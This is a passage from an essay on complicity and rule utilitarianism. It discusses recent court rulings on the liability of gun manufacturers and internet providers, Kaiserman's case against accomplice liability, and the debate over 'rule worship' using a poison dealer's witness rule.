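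The Court ruled unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided the shops' illegal sales. Quoting Learned Hand, the justices held that an accomplice must take part in a crime as "something that he wishes to bring about". A merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. In the Court's view, Mexico had plausibly alleged only indifference. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who supplied the shops, and Mexico had not identified the shops that broke the law.

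The Court's example of a seller who crossed the line was Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor in the years before 1943. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this one at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, even after the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

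In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to copyright. Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices that people were using its connections to share music illegally. In about two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for illegal sharing and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court overturned the judgment, holding that a provider is liable only if it encourages the copying or offers a service tailored to it.

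Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to the majority's rule. Congress had offered internet providers protection from such lawsuits if they cut off repeat offenders in appropriate cases. Under that rule, she wrote, providers can serve every infringer "without fear of liability and without lifting a finger to prevent infringement." Her argument is the same as the one about the dealer who never checks. She added that the common law sometimes treats near-certain knowledge as intent, so a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone may count as intending to help.

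A utilitarian could still defend the result in Cox's case. Each notice identified an internet connection rather than a person, so cutting off a household might punish a family for what a neighbour did on their Wi-Fi, and losing the internet would probably hurt them far more than a few copied songs hurt Sony. The gun manufacturers are harder to excuse, because the harm includes murders and Mexico's proposed precautions, such as forbidding shops to sell guns in bulk to one customer, would be a small burden on most honest buyers. The best argument for the Court's decision is that legislatures are better placed than juries to choose such precautions. Jackson made a version of it when she wrote that Congress had wanted the democratic process to set the terms of gun control. That is a good reason for courts to hold back only if legislatures then act.

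States have some room to choose a stricter rule. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the gun industry's challenge to a 2021 New York law that allows lawsuits against gunmakers, wholesalers and dealers for endangering the public (Stemple, 2026, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law*). Later that month, however, the Court ruled that the federal law on torture does not allow victims to sue companies for aiding the torturers (*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*).

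### The case against accomplice liability

Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, argues that the criminal law should stop convicting helpers of the principal's crime, whatever the helper's state of mind. In one of his cases, a gun trader sells a gun to a customer who she knows wants to kill somebody, and she doesn't care whether he does. Under English law, she is guilty of murder if he does.

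Kaiserman thinks one problem is that people who help only a little can be found guilty of the same crime as the people they help. American courts have treated people as guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a till, and of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller his lunch. Judges can often adjust the sentence, but in England a helper convicted of murder must get a life sentence. In one report on English attitudes, nearly 80% of people thought murder charges were inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer.

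Another problem is that the helper's guilt depends on the principal's. Suppose someone hands a friend a loaded gun, says it holds blanks, and urges him to scare a third person by firing it at them, and the third person dies. The friend did not mean to hurt anybody, so he is not a murderer, and the liar therefore cannot be an accomplice to murder. Courts may get around this by treating the friend as the liar's tool, though Kaiserman doubts that this works in every case. His most basic objection is that it is wrong to convict people of crimes they did not commit.

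He proposes new crimes of contributing to a harm, with sentences that depend partly on the size of the contribution. He measures each contribution by dividing the probability of the harm given that contributing event by the sum of the probabilities of the harm given each contributing event. Suppose a killer gets a gun from one helper and the victim's address from another. Guns are easy to get but the victim is in hiding, so the chance of a death is 10% given the sale and 70% given the address. If we take the killer's resolve for granted, the seller's share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%, and the informer's is 87.5%.

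Much of this should appeal to utilitarians. Kaiserman thinks that, other things being equal, it is morally irrelevant whether a contribution to a harm passes through another person's choice. He accepts that the law should deter helpers and thinks his new crimes would do so. They might deter helpers better, if juries that hesitate to convict a shopkeeper of murder would readily convict her of a lesser crime. New York already has such a crime, criminal facilitation, for some people who supply the means for a felony.

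But the way he measures contributions would weaken deterrence where there are many suppliers. In a city with 50 gun shops, a killer refused by one can easily buy from another, so each seller's contribution is small and the sentence is light. Yet if all 50 refused known killers, many of those killers would have no gun. A rule utilitarian would base the penalty on the harm prevented if sellers in general refused, which may be far more than any one of them could prevent alone.

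### Worshipping rules

Suppose the law requires a witness for every sale of poison. A farmer comes in to buy some at closing time, when nobody else is there. The dealer has known him for 40 years and is rightly sure that he is honest. If the dealer makes him come back tomorrow, the farmer loses 1 unit of well-being and nobody gains. An act utilitarian will tell the dealer to sell, while a rule utilitarian seems committed to telling him to refuse. J. J. C. Smart called refusing in such cases "rule worship". He argued that utilitarians value rules because they promote well-being, so it is irrational to keep a rule when breaking it would promote well-being more.

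One reply is that people who feel sure are sometimes wrong. The farmer who poisoned his brother had been a customer for twenty years. An exception for customers whom the dealer trusts would do 1 unit of good each time the dealer was right and 2,000 units of harm each time the dealer was wrong, so it would do more good than harm only if dealers misjudged fewer than about one trusted customer in 2,000. If caterpillars were about to destroy a crop worth 200 units overnight, an exception would do more good than harm if dealers were wrong less than one time in eleven. A good rule might therefore allow exceptions for emergencies but not for convenience.

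Critics object that the same reasoning would add every exception that does good. The rule would then become "have a witness unless selling without one would do more good", which is act utilitarianism again. David Lyons argued in 1965 that some forms of rule utilitarianism collapse in this way. Rule utilitarians usually answer that ordinary people must be able to learn and apply the rule. Dealers can recognise a crop in danger, but the most gullible dealers would most often use the exception "unless you are right to trust him".

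This explains why the rule should not contain the exception, but not why a dealer who is right about this farmer should obey the rule tonight. Brad Hooker answers that rule consequentialists need not have maximising the good as their overriding aim. They may hold the theory because it fits and explains our firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do, and then they can consistently keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good. He also includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which limits how much harm keeping the other rules can do. The reply shows that rule consequentialists can be consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who became a utilitarian because only well-being seemed to matter in itself.

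An act utilitarian can still support the law on witnesses, because passing a law is an act, and passing this one may have better results than any alternative. So act and rule utilitarians may agree about what Parliament should do and disagree only about what the dealer should do at closing time. The act utilitarian may even say that the dealer was right to sell and that a magistrate who hears of it should impose a fine, much as Smart said about the Frenchman who heated his house in wartime. The fine does not help the farmer, but if magistrates excused every dealer whose customer turned out to be honest, nearly all the dealers who sold without a witness would escape a fine, and other dealers would soon stop looking for witnesses.
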